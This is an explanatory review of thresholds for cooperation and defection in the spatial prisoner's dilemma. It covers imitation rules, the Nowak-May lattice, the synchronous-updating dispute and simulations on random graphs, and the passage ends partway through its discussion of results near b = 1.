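# Full cooperation, coexistence and defection in the spatial prisoner's dilemma: the two temptation thresholds on lattices and networks

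## The game, the imitation rules and what the two thresholds mean

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a family of mathematical models in which players occupy the sites of a lattice or the nodes of a network, play a game of cooperation and defection with their neighbours, and copy neighbours who score well. Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the best-known version in 1992. Biologists took it up as a possible explanation of cooperation among unrelated animals, and statistical physicists took an interest because its populations switch from one kind of behaviour to another as a single parameter changes, much as matter does at a phase transition.

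That parameter is the temptation $b$, the payoff to a defector who meets a cooperator when mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1. At low temptation the whole population can end up cooperating, and at high temptation everyone ends up defecting. Both strategies often persist in a range of $b$ between these extremes, bounded by the lower threshold $b_{c1}$ and the upper threshold $b_{c2}$. The thresholds depend on the network and the copying rule. In some cases they coincide, or the lower one falls outside the values of $b$ that make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

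### The payoffs

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each receive the reward $R$, and two defectors each receive the punishment $P$. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation $T$ and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff $S$. The game is a dilemma when $T > R > P > S$. *Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999) gives the example $T=4$, $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$. Defecting raises a player's payoff from 3 to 4 against a cooperator and from 0 to 1 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player can gain by switching alone.

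Most of the work on lattices uses a simpler game with one free number, the weak prisoner's dilemma:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| Player defects | $b$ | 0 |

Here $R = 1$, $T = b > 1$, and $P = S = 0$. Many papers consider values of $b$ only up to 2 because the repeated dilemma also requires $2R > T + S$, which ensures that two steady cooperators do better than two players who take turns exploiting each other.

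Setting $P = S$ puts the game on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the Snowdrift game, where $S$ exceeds $P$ and a player facing a defector does better to cooperate. On the border, a player facing a defector earns nothing either way, so defection is never worse but no longer always better. Szabó and Fáth, in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, treat the weak game as the limit in which $S$ approaches $P$ from below, and they report Nowak and May's finding that the lattice game keeps its qualitative behaviour when $S$ is slightly negative. A more negative $S$ makes it harder for cooperators to spread. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, showed that on a lattice with four neighbours, if players copy the best scorer in their neighbourhood, a two-by-two patch of cooperators can grow at its corners when $T < 2 + 2S$. With $S = 0$, the patch grows up to a temptation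 of 2. With $S = -0.5$, the limit is 1, so the patch cannot grow anywhere in the dilemma, where $T > 1$. Thresholds for the weak game therefore apply to the mildest case of the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why cooperation dies out without a network

Suppose that nobody has fixed neighbours. Each player meets $z$ opponents picked at random from a very large population in which a fraction $\rho$ cooperates. On average a cooperator earns $U_C = z\rho$ and a defector earns $U_D = zb\rho$. The standard description of what follows is the replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to its advantage over the population's average payoff:

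$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \rho(1-\rho)(U_C - U_D) = -z(b-1)\,\rho^2(1-\rho).$$

As long as both strategies are present, $z$, $\rho^2$ and $1-\rho$ are all positive. The right-hand side therefore has the same sign as $-(b-1)$, which is negative for every $b$ above 1. Cooperators and defectors meet the same share of cooperators, but defectors earn more from each one, so cooperation dies out from any starting mix of the two strategies.

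Adding mistakes to the copying does not help. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, derive the corresponding equation for a rule with noise $K$, which for the weak game reads

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = -\rho(1-\rho)\tanh\!\left(\frac{z(b-1)\rho}{2K}\right).$$

The hyperbolic tangent has the same sign as its argument, so noise changes the speed of cooperation's decline but not its direction. Below $b = 1$ the sign flips and everyone ends up cooperating. A well-mixed population therefore has a single threshold, at $b = 1$, and no coexistence region.

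This argument assumes that both strategies meet the same share of cooperators, which fails when players have fixed neighbours. On a line, where each player has two neighbours, cooperators still lose at the edge of every cooperating stretch. The cooperator there has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, while the defector next to it earns at least $b$. On a two-dimensional lattice, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster can have several cooperating neighbours and earn more in total than the defector it faces. Szabó and colleagues identify this possible advantage, and whether cooperators can use it depends on how players copy one another.

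### Three ways to imitate

Each player adds up its payoffs from the games with all its neighbours, then compares its total with one or more of theirs. Three rules for the comparison recur in the literature.

Under unconditional imitation, as Segovia-Martin (2026) states it in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, each player finds the highest payoff among its neighbours and itself, and switches to that player's strategy only if the payoff is strictly higher than its own. The rule is deterministic. A cooperator's total is a whole number and a defector's is a whole multiple of $b$, so the ranking of any two players can change only when $b$ passes a ratio of small whole numbers, such as $7/5$ or $5/3$. Changing $b$ between two consecutive ratios of this kind has no effect, so results change in steps.

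The Fermi rule takes its name from a function in physics. A player $x$ picks one neighbour $y$ at random and copies it with probability

$$W = \frac{1}{1+\exp[(U_x-U_y)/K]},$$

where $U_x$ and $U_y$ are the two totals. The noise $K$ governs how often players copy a neighbour who scored worse. With $K = 0.1$, a player copies a neighbour who is 0.2 behind about 12 per cent of the time, and one who is a full point behind about once in 22,000 tries. As $K$ grows without limit, the choice becomes a coin toss. Some authors use the inverse, $\beta = 1/K$, and call it the strength of selection.

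In proportional imitation, the player also picks a neighbour at random, but copies that neighbour only if it scored more, with probability proportional to the payoff difference. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, divide the difference by its largest possible value, which for the weak game is $b$ times the larger of the two players' numbers of neighbours. This keeps the probability between 0 and 1. In a well-mixed population, the rule yields the replicator equation.

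*How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) found that the two random rules, proportional imitation and the Fermi rule, lead to very similar final outcomes when the Fermi rule's noise is low. Physicists still have a reason to prefer the Fermi rule for locating thresholds. *Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) explains that proportional imitation has a kink where two payoffs are equal. The kink hardly changes the average level of cooperation, but it affects the fluctuations, which physicists examine to identify a transition.

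### When players update

In synchronous updating, all players collect their payoffs and then revise their strategies at once, like generations that do not overlap. In one-at-a-time updating, the computer repeatedly picks a random player and lets it revise its strategy. In a population of $N$, one Monte Carlo step consists of $N$ picks, so each player gets one turn per step on average.

The choice between synchronous and one-at-a-time updating caused an early dispute. In 1993, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance showed that, for one value of the temptation, cooperation in Nowak and May's model vanished when players updated one at a time. They argued that synchronous updating needs an implausible global clock. Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied with a range of other cases in which cooperation survived. According to Roca and colleagues, later work showed that the effect was limited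 to particular instances of the dilemma. The choice of updating still matters when locating a threshold. Synchronous unconditional imitation can settle into mixed patterns that stay fixed or cycle through a few shapes. Szabó and Fáth find no such frozen patterns under the Fermi rule with one-at-a-time updating. Most studies pair unconditional imitation with synchronous updating and the Fermi rule with one-at-a-time updating, so a comparison between them usually changes both the imitation rule and the updating.

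### The networks

A player's degree is its number of neighbours. On the square lattice the degree is either four, counting the sites to the north, south, east and west, or eight, counting the diagonals as well. Researchers usually join opposite edges of the lattice in simulations so that no player sits at a border. The four-neighbour lattice contains no triangles, because no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other, while the eight-neighbour lattice contains many.

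A random regular graph gives every player the same number of neighbours (the degree), as a lattice does, but without the lattice's geometry. Segovia-Martin, for instance, draws one network uniformly from all those in which 10,000 players have exactly eight neighbours each. Short loops become vanishingly rare as such a network grows, so any player's surroundings look like a branching tree. Comparing this graph with a lattice of the same degree isolates the effect of local geometry.

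In an Erdős-Rényi graph, each pair of players has the same small probability of being linked, independently of all other pairs. Degrees therefore vary only modestly. With an average degree of four, most players have between two and six neighbours.

A Barabási-Albert network has far more unequal degrees. It grows from a small core, one player at a time. Each newcomer links to $m$ existing players, chosen with probability proportional to their degree, so early arrivals accumulate links. The share of players with degree $z$ falls off roughly as $2m^2/z^3$. For $m = 2$, the average degree is about four, but about one player in 2,500 has a hundred links or more. These hubs play more games than other players and can earn far more, since payoffs add up over games.

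Unequal degrees also mean that the choice $P = S = 0$ can affect the outcome. Adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing under any of the three imitation rules if all players have the same degree, because every total shifts by the same amount, but if degrees differ, the totals of players with more neighbours shift more.

### A patch of nine cooperators

A small calculation shows how these ingredients combine. Take the lattice with eight neighbours and place a three-by-three block of cooperators, in bold below, in a sea of defectors. The totals are

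$$
\begin{array}{ccccc}
b & 2b & 3b & 2b & b\\
2b & \mathbf{3} & \mathbf{5} & \mathbf{3} & 2b\\
3b & \mathbf{5} & \mathbf{8} & \mathbf{5} & 3b\\
2b & \mathbf{3} & \mathbf{5} & \mathbf{3} & 2b\\
b & 2b & 3b & 2b & b
\end{array}
$$

and defectors farther out earn nothing. Let $b = 1.6$, so that the best-placed defectors earn 4.8. Under unconditional imitation no cooperator switches, because each of the nine either is the central player or has it as a neighbour, and its total of 8 is the highest anywhere. A defector facing the middle of a side compares its own 4.8 with the 5 across the border and starts to cooperate. The defectors on either side of it see the same 5 and do likewise. Only the four defectors at the diagonal corners hold out, since the best score they can see is a fellow defector's 3.2. After one step the block has grown from 9 players to 21.

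The sides advance when $3b < 5$, or $b < 5/3$. Between $5/3$ and $8/3$ the block stands still, because defectors on its border outscore the cooperators on its sides but not the one at its centre. Above $8/3$ the block collapses.

The same block is permanently stable under one rule, but it can lose its corners under the two random rules. A corner cooperator earns 3 and now compares itself with one randomly chosen neighbour instead of copying the centre. Five of its eight neighbours defect. With $K = 0.1$, it copies a defector who earns 4.8 almost surely if it picks one of the two, a defector who earns 3.2 with probability 0.88 if it picks one of those two, and the one who earns 1.6 practically never. It therefore switches to defection with probability 0.47 each time it updates. Under proportional imitation the probability is lower, about 0.04, because that rule makes all switching slow.

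These numbers also change if each player plays a game against itself, as in some papers. Nowak and Sigmund trace this self-interaction to Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which every strategy also played against a copy of itself. It adds 1 to every cooperator's total and nothing to any defector's. In the block above, the totals of 8, 5 and 3 become 9, 6 and 4, so the sides advance up to $b = 2$ instead of $5/3$, and the block survives up to 3 instead of $8/3$. Nowak and Sigmund say that the main results do not depend on this detail. That is fair for the claim that cooperators can persist, but the thresholds do change, so two published thresholds are comparable only if both papers include self-interaction or both leave it out.

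### What the thresholds mean

An imitating player can adopt only a strategy that a neighbour already uses. Once no defectors remain, defection cannot return, and the same holds for cooperation. All-cooperate and all-defect are therefore absorbing states, which the dynamics can enter but not leave. If players also switched strategies spontaneously at a small rate, neither state would be absorbing.

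In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke define two thresholds for the temptation $b$. Below the lower threshold $b_{c1}$, defectors eventually die out, however they are arranged, leaving only cooperators. Above the upper threshold $b_{c2}$, cooperators die out, leaving only defectors. Both strategies survive in the coexistence region, $b_{c1} < b < b_{c2}$.

The definition of $b_{c1}$ does not require it to be above 1. It is above 1 in Szabó and Tőke's model, which includes self-interaction, but Szabó and Fáth place it at 0.952 for the four-neighbour lattice with $K = 0.4$ and no self-interaction. When the temptation is below 1, defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating with one, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. In this case, therefore, no prisoner's dilemma ends in full cooperation, and only the upper threshold falls within the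 game.

The definition also assumes a very large population. Under the Fermi rule, any finite population eventually reaches one of the two absorbing states, because an unlucky run of copying can always wipe out a strategy. The time this takes grows very rapidly with the number of players. Coexistence means that it grows without bound, so an infinite population stays mixed forever. Unconditional imitation, by contrast, can lock even a small lattice into a mixed pattern permanently. Whether both strategies survive can then depend on the starting pattern, so a threshold under this rule needs a stated starting condition.

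Survival in this sense differs from invasion, which concerns whether a few newcomers can spread among players of the other kind. In the weak game, a lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing, but a compact patch of cooperators may grow, so whether cooperators can invade depends on the size and shape of the initial group. A lone defector among cooperators scores higher than all its neighbours, and one of them soon copies it. The two defectors then reduce each other's payoffs, and at low temptation one of them soon goes back to cooperating. Szabó and Tőke describe the resulting small groups of defectors as random walkers that merge when they collide and sometimes vanish. Defectors can therefore invade any neighbourhood and still die out in the population as a whole.

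Mathematical work on these games often uses another test. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews results on the probability that a single cooperator's strategy takes over a population of $N$ players. Selection "favours" cooperation if this probability exceeds $1/N$, its value when payoffs have no influence. In a population of 10,000, a chance of 2 in 10,000 passes the test, although defection wins the other 9,998 times. Such a result does not locate $b_{c1}$ or $b_{c2}$.

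Finally, a simulation shows only which strategies are present when the run stops. Hauert let lattices of 51 by 51 players settle for 24 generations and averaged over the next 24. He warned that the population may take extremely long to settle near the border between cooperation and defection, and that the method tends to overestimate how common the rarer strategy is. Roca and colleagues later judged the results for the random rules inaccurate because the runs were more than ten times too short. Segovia-Martin measures cooperation after 100 synchronous steps, which is enough where the pattern has frozen but less conclusive where clusters are still changing. Small populations can cause the opposite error, because a strategy that would persist in a large system can die out by chance when few players use it. Hauert and Szabó therefore used up to a million players near the upper threshold.

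Averages over many runs can also mislead. A mean cooperation level of 40 per cent may reflect coexistence, with 40 per cent of the players in each population cooperating indefinitely, or it may mean that 40 per cent of the runs ended in all-cooperate and the rest in all-defect. Wang and colleagues note that when payoffs have little influence on copying, the average measures the share of runs that end in all-cooperate. Distinguishing coexistence from a mix of these outcomes therefore requires looking at the individual runs.

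## The Nowak-May lattice: best-neighbour imitation with eight neighbours

Nowak and May published their lattice game in *Nature* in 1992 and a second paper in 1993. In their main version, players on a square lattice each have eight neighbours and update synchronously by unconditional imitation. Cooperators and defectors coexisted over a broad range of temptations. In one narrow range, the pattern never stopped changing, but the share of cooperators stayed nearly constant.

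May describes the experiments in *Necessity and Chance*, the text of a January 1994 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. Each player also played against itself, which May considers reasonable if a site holds an organised group. The lattices had at least 20 players on a side. Many of the pictures come from a 99 by 99 lattice, and a measurement of cooperation over time comes from a 400 by 400 lattice. Players at the edges had fewer neighbours, but joining opposite edges instead made no qualitative difference. Some runs started from a random mixture, for example 90 per cent cooperators, and others from a regular pattern, such as one defector in the middle of a field of cooperators.

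The five-by-five square around a player determines what it does next, because its neighbours' scores depend on their own neighbours.

### The patterns as temptation rises

Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, runs the same game without self-interaction on a lattice of 100 by 100 players with joined edges. Random starts led to these patterns:

| $b$ | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | Mostly cooperators; isolated static lines of defectors, and a few single defectors that swell to blocks of nine and shrink back |
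| 1.15 | The lines of defectors oscillate at their ends |
| 1.24 | The lines begin to connect |
| 1.35 | A pulsating network of defectors, with lines between one and three players thick |
| 1.55 | An irregular but static network of defectors; cooperators still dominate |
| 1.65 | Mostly defectors; clusters of cooperators grow, collide, break up and form again |
| 1.70 | Mostly defectors, almost static, with a few clusters of cooperators |

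Without self-interaction, the majority shifts from cooperators to defectors between $b = 1.55$ and $b = 1.65$. With self-interaction, it shifts at $b = 9/5$. *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* (2017) found that the average share of cooperators from random starts drops at this value from between 0.7 and 0.9 to about 0.3. *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices* (2018) describes fairly static webs of defectors below $9/5$, and above it a pattern that changes substantially within a few steps. *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games* (2021) also finds that the share of cooperators changes discontinuously between regimes.

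### Why only certain fractions matter

The ranking of two players changes only where $b$ passes a ratio of their numbers of cooperating neighbours. With eight neighbours and no self-interaction, just ten such ratios lie between 1 and 2:

$$\tfrac{8}{7},\ \tfrac{7}{6},\ \tfrac{6}{5},\ \tfrac{5}{4},\ \tfrac{4}{3},\ \tfrac{7}{5},\ \tfrac{3}{2},\ \tfrac{8}{5},\ \tfrac{5}{3},\ \tfrac{7}{4}.$$

Self-interaction raises the highest possible cooperator score to 9 and adds $9/8$, $9/7$ and $9/5$. (Nowak's own list for the game without self-interaction ends with $9/5$, but no cooperator can earn 9 in that game.)

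With self-interaction, no such fraction lies between $9/5$ and 2, so runs at $b = 1.81$ and $b = 1.99$ from the same start give every player the same strategy at every step. But crossing a fraction on the list does not always change the population visibly, and *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games* warns against reading the list as boundaries between regimes. A fraction matters only if the two scores are the highest cooperator score and the highest defector score among some player and its neighbours.

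The fate of a single defector among cooperators accounts for much of the table. In the game without self-interaction, the defector earns $8b$, its neighbours earn 7, and the cooperators beyond them earn 8. At any $b$ above 1 all eight neighbours therefore copy it, and a three-by-three block of defectors forms. The defectors at the block's corners now earn $5b$ and those in the middle of its sides earn $3b$, while the cooperators just outside earn 5, 6 or 7. Nowak works out what follows:

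- Below $b = 6/5$ the eight outer defectors all see a better-paid cooperator and switch back. The single defector remains, and the cycle repeats every two steps.
- Between $6/5$ and $7/5$ only the corner defectors switch back at first. They leave a cross of five, which shrinks to a single defector one step later, so the cycle takes three steps.
- Between $7/5$ and $8/5$ the block stays as it is.
- Above $8/5$ it grows to 25 defectors and keeps expanding.

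The blinking defectors at $b = 1.10$, the frozen network at $b = 1.55$ and the reversal above $8/5$ all match this calculation, though explaining the reversal also requires knowing when cooperators can advance.

### The window in which both strategies expand

On a long straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and the defector facing it has three. A border defector has no higher-scoring defector among its neighbours, so it switches to cooperation if the cooperators opposite score higher. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours. The cooperators next to that corner also have neighbours whose own eight neighbours all cooperate, so they switch to defection only if the corner defector outscores those fully surrounded cooperators.

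| | With self-interaction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator on a straight border earns | 6 | 5 |
| Defector facing it earns | $3b$ | $3b$ |
| Cooperators advance along straight borders if | $b < 2$ | $b < 5/3$ |
| Defector at the corner of a block earns | $5b$ | $5b$ |
| Fully protected cooperator earns | 9 | 8 |
| Defectors advance at corners if | $b > 9/5$ | $b > 8/5$ |

Both conditions hold in Nowak and May's window, $9/5 < b < 2$. Blocks of defectors grow at their corners while cooperators invade them along their sides. Straight borders break up, the fragments form new corners and sides, and neither strategy can eliminate the other. Without self-interaction, the window is $8/5 < b < 5/3$, a third as wide.

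Self-interaction also helps small groups of cooperators grow. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator earns 4, including the game against itself, and the best-placed defectors outside earn $2b$. The block therefore grows up to $b = 2$, the same limit as for a straight border. Without self-interaction, each cooperator in the block earns 3, so the block grows only when $b < 3/2$ and vanishes when $b > 3/2$. Between $3/2$ and $5/3$, Nowak found a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that moves through a field of defectors. When two walkers collide, they can make cooperation spread across the lattice.

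The window found in the weak game, where $P = 0$, disappears if the punishment $P$ for mutual defection is too large. May reports that a small positive $P$ does not change the findings qualitatively, and the border conditions show how small it must be. With self-interaction, a defector on a straight border earns $3b + 6P$ and one at a corner earns $5b + 4P$. Cooperators advance if $b < 2 - 2P$ and defectors advance if $b > (9 - 4P)/5$, so the window closes at $P = 1/6$.

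Lowering the sucker's payoff $S$ below zero has a similar effect. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009) gives $5 + 3S > 3T$, or $b < 5/3 + S$, as the condition for a straight front of cooperators to advance without self-interaction. The corner condition remains $b > 8/5$, because a fully protected cooperator never receives $S$. The two conditions therefore stop overlapping when $S$ falls to $-1/15$. Coexistence in static patterns does not depend on this overlap.

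### A steady share of about 0.318

Inside the window the pattern changes from generation to generation, but the share of cooperators settles near one value. May shows a run on a 400 by 400 lattice that started with 60 per cent cooperators, in which their share fluctuated around 0.318 over 300 generations. According to May, almost all starting proportions and arrangements lead to the same level. *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices* found a mean of about 0.31 in its own simulations, and Nowak gives roughly 0.30 for the narrower window without self-interaction.

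The third decimal comes from a rough calculation for one special start, a single defector in an endless field of cooperators. After $t$ generations the defector's descendants lie within a square of side $2t+1$. Whenever $t$ is a power of 2, the structure has straight outer borders and fills this square. It then grows at the corners and erodes along the sides until it is square again at generation $2t$. Nowak and May estimated that $i$ steps into this cycle there are about $4(2i)(2t+1-2i)$ cooperators inside an enclosing square of side $2t+1+2i$. For large $t$, with $s = i/t$, the share of cooperators is then $4s(1-s)/(1+s)^2$. It rises from zero to one half a third of the way through the cycle and then falls back to zero. Its average over the cycle is

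$$4\int_0^1 \frac{s(1-s)}{(1+s)^2}\,ds = 12\ln 2 - 8 \approx 0.318.$$

May calls the approximation crude but says it fits the symmetrical patterns better than he and Nowak had expected. They did not know why it also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts. The number therefore describes the simulations well, but there is no proof that it is the exact long-run value.

The symmetrical runs also produced the pictures that made the model famous. Because the rules treat all directions alike, a symmetrical start stays symmetrical, and a single defector generates a changing series of designs that resemble Persian carpets. A finite lattice has a finite number of possible patterns, and each pattern determines the next, so every run must end in a fixed pattern or a repeating cycle. Nowak notes that reaching this end can take longer than the lifetime of the universe, so the word "chaos"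 is still apt in practice.

Outside the window, the starting pattern matters much more. Nowak found that the final share of cooperators depends strongly on it both below $8/5$ and above $5/3$. This is expected where patterns freeze. A single cooperator disappears in one step, as does an isolated two-by-two block when $b > 3/2$, so a sparse random start may contain few groups that can survive.

### Invasion is not extinction

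These four fractions mark where one strategy starts or stops spreading from certain shapes. They are not thresholds in the sense of $b_{c1}$ or $b_{c2}$, because they do not determine whether the other strategy dies out.

Below $b_{c1}$, defectors must disappear however they are arranged. A single defector never disappears when $b > 1$. In the game without self-interaction, it blinks, freezes into a block of nine or spreads. It would start to cooperate only if its score of $8b$ were below its neighbours' score of 7, which requires $b < 7/8$. Self-interaction raises the neighbours' score to 8 and this limit to 1. *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* likewise finds that defectors always lose below $b = 1$. With or without self-interaction, no temptation $b > 1$ guarantees full cooperation, so $b_{c1}$ is at most 1.

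At the upper end, cooperators without self-interaction stop advancing along straight borders at $b = 5/3$, but clusters of them survive at $b = 1.70$, and a block of nine survives well above that. Both strategies can therefore persist on either side of the window, which lies strictly inside the coexistence region.

An early attempt to interpret the window as a physical phase transition has the same difficulty. *Phase Transition in Evolutionary Games* examined cooperator clusters for $1.8 < b < 2.0$ and found clusters of all sizes, with a scaling exponent in the range seen in physical phase transitions. It inferred that the population passes from cooperators to defectors as $b$ rises through this region. Clusters of all sizes are typical of a critical point, but the dynamics here are identical throughout the region. The share of cooperators jumps to about 0.32 at $b = 9/5$ and stays there.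 This evidence fits a shift to a defector majority better than a gradual approach to the extinction of cooperators.

### Five regimes with four neighbours

Nowak and May found many of their results by simulation. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the corresponding regimes for the lattice with four neighbours and no self-interaction, where there are few enough configurations to check them all. They classified players near a border by strategy and number of cooperating neighbours, then worked out which kinds could take over which others.

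Three comparisons decide most cases. In the weak game, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours outscores a defector with one if $2 > b$, and a cooperator with three outscores a defector with two if $3 > 2b$. A defector with three cooperating neighbours always outscores them, but if $4 > 3b$, those that also have a neighbour earning the full 4 keep cooperating. Schweitzer and colleagues distinguish five regimes, A to E, according to which of these conditions hold.

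| Regime | Outcome | Range in the weak game |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperators in the majority, in large stationary domains | $1 < b < 4/3$ |
| B | Cooperators in the minority, in a constantly changing pattern | $4/3 < b < 3/2$ |
| C | Cooperators in the minority, in small clusters | $3/2 < b < 2$ |
| D | Defectors take over from random starts; only two domains with a straight border can coexist | $2 < b < 4$ |
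| E | Defectors take over from every start | $b > 4$ |

Schweitzer and colleagues consider the weak game only up to $b = 2$ and therefore conclude that D and E do not occur in it. The last two ranges in the table follow from setting $S = P = 0$ in their inequalities without that cap. These ranges suggest an upper threshold at $b = 2$ for random starts, at the edge of the range most papers examine. Consistent with this, a plus-shaped group of five cooperators stays unchanged at every temptation from 1 to 2 and collapses above 2, because its centre earns 4 and the best-placed defectors earn $2b$.

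Schweitzer and colleagues simulated a 40 by 40 lattice of players with payoffs $R = 3$, $S = 0$ and a positive $P$. In regime A cooperators became the majority almost regardless of whether they started as 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the population, or as a single block of nine. In regime B the block grew, split and re-formed without settling. In the run for regime C, with $T = 4.5$ and $P = 1$, the block grew from 9 cooperators to 13 and stopped. The textbook payoffs $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $S = 0$ fall on the border between C and D, and from a random start they lead to full defection.

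The label "small clusters" describes the weak game less well than it describes the game with those payoffs. With $P = 0$ and $b$ between $3/2$ and 2, Nowak observed clusters that keep expanding horizontally and vertically into a network like railway lines. The two accounts agree on the changing regime for $b$ between $4/3$ and $3/2$. More recently, *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) studies chaos in the four-neighbour model across two-by-two games, including Snowdrift.

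### The dispute over synchronous updating

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected to updating all players on a global clock because individuals in most social settings act at different and unrelated times, often on delayed or imperfect information. They granted that seasons can synchronise reproduction in living things, but argued that a simulation of a system without a common clock should update at most one player at a time.

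They tested this on Nowak and May's example, a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 lattice of cooperators, with self-interaction and fixed boundaries. Synchronous updating reproduced the symmetrical carpet. When randomly chosen players switched one at a time, still copying the best scorer in their neighbourhood, everyone defected within about a hundred generations. They reported the same outcome from every starting configuration with at least one defector. In a further experiment, also without a common clock, players responded to out-of-date scores, and longer delays led to more cooperation in the long run.

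A straight border shows part of the reason. At $b = 1.9$, with self-interaction, each defector on the border earns 5.7 and has a cooperating neighbour that earns 6. Under synchronous updating the whole row switches at once and the front moves forward intact. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and earn 7.6, while their highest-earning cooperating neighbour earns 7. They keep defecting, and the player who switched returns to defection at its next turn. A straight front therefore cannot start a new row this way once $4b > 7$, or $b > 7/4$, which covers the whole window. Defectors still spread at corners in this window. A new row that is already two or more players wide can extend sideways, so this calculation does not prove that cooperators must lose. It fits Nowak's later explanation that random timing disturbs straight borders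 and that irregular borders favour defectors.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations that varied both the timing and the copying rule. As Nowak and Sigmund describe them, a site goes to a cooperator with probability

$$\frac{\sum_i A_i^m s_i}{\sum_i A_i^m},$$

where the sums run over the players competing for the site, $A_i$ is a player's score, and $s_i$ is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The exponent $m$ controls how much scores count. At $m = 0$ they have no influence, at $m = 1$ a player's chance is proportional to its score, and as $m$ grows without limit the best scorer always wins, as in the original model. The authors mapped the outcomes for temptations between 1 and 2 and for the whole range of $m$, with both kinds of updating.

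The maps partly support the objection. When the best scorer always wins, coexistence at high temptation occurs only with synchronous updating. But cooperators survive in substantial regions of the map under either timing, and at $m = 1$ they survive for more values of the temptation when players update one at a time. The range at $m = 1$ is small under both timings, though, because high scores inside a cluster do little to help it expand. For some settings, cooperators died out even though their average payoff was consistently higher than the defectors'. Only scores near the border affect who gains ground, and the few defectors with cooperating neighbours do best there.

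The same group tried irregular arrangements of players and random dispersal, and neither changed the results much. In another variant, sites among players with low payoffs could stay empty. Defectors then undermined their own surroundings and cooperators moved into the gaps, which sustained cooperation even at $m = 1$ and very high temptations. May concluded that coexistence over a broad band of temptations survives all these changes, while the Persian carpet patterns do not. May also rejected the view that biological time is always continuous, considering it extreme.

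Later work supports this division. Nowak shows a block of nine cooperators invading a field of defectors under one-at-a-time updating at $b = 1.59$, without self-interaction, just below the point where blocks of defectors start to grow. Hauert found that the general effects of a lattice hardly depend on the timing of updates. But that survey sampled the temptation in steps of 0.2, so it could not have settled the argument about the eight-neighbour window, which without self-interaction falls between the sampled values 1.6 and 1.8. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009) studied timing between synchronous and one-at-a-time updating and reported evidence of a first-order (abrupt) transition.

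Huberman and Glance were thus right that the window's endless motion and steady cooperator fraction of 0.318 occur only when players switch simultaneously. Players must also strictly copy the best scorer, since random imitation removes the window even when cooperators and defectors still coexist. The frozen patterns are less sensitive to timing. With four neighbours, for instance, the plus of five cooperators survives under simultaneous or asynchronous updating because neither its members nor the defectors around it ever have a reason to switch.

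## The same deterministic rule on a lattice and on random graphs

The conditions for corners and straight borders depend on the geometry of the lattice. To see how much of the cooperation also depends on that geometry, Segovia-Martin ran unconditional imitation on two networks in which every player has eight neighbours: a 100 by 100 lattice with joined edges and a random regular graph of 10,000 players. The game is the weak prisoner's dilemma without self-interaction. Each player started as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability, and players updated synchronously for 100 steps. The temptation ranged from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, with three added values around $5/3$. Segovia-Martin did 1,000 runs per value on each network, using the same random graph throughout.

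### Two staircases

The mean share of cooperators at the end of the runs was:

| $b$ | Lattice | Random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 and 1.10 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| 1.15 | 0.882 | 0.635 |
| 1.30 | 0.903 | 0.434 |
| 1.45 | 0.880 | 0.190 |
| 1.50 | 0.901 | 0.071 |
| 1.55 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 and 1.66 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 1.67 to 1.70 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 to 1.95 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |
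| 2.00 | 0.000008 | 0.0003 |

Some rows cover several temptations because no ratio of two possible scores lies between them and the results were identical.

Other sampled values fall exactly on such a ratio. At $b = 1.60 = 8/5$, a defector with five cooperating neighbours ties with a cooperator with eight. Players copy only strictly higher scores, so the outcome at a tie can differ from the outcomes at slightly lower and higher $b$. The lattice's level of 0.43 at $b = 1.60$ holds only at that point, and between $8/5$ and $5/3$ the level is 0.21. Roca and colleagues found a similar isolated point at $b = 1.4 = 7/5$, with different results at 1.3999 and 1.4001. Segovia-Martin's lattice curve also dips to 0.824 at this value.

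The lattice curve therefore has two large falls. At $8/5$, where blocks of defectors begin to grow at their corners, cooperation drops from 0.88 to 0.21. At $5/3$, where cooperators stop advancing along straight borders, it drops to 0.0002. On the random graph, cooperation first falls at $8/7$, from 0.92 to 0.64, and almost disappears at $3/2$.

### Why some defectors remain near $b = 1$

Neither network reaches full cooperation, even at the lowest temptations. On the lattice, Segovia-Martin attributes the 5 or 6 per cent shortfall to thin lines of defectors that never disappear.

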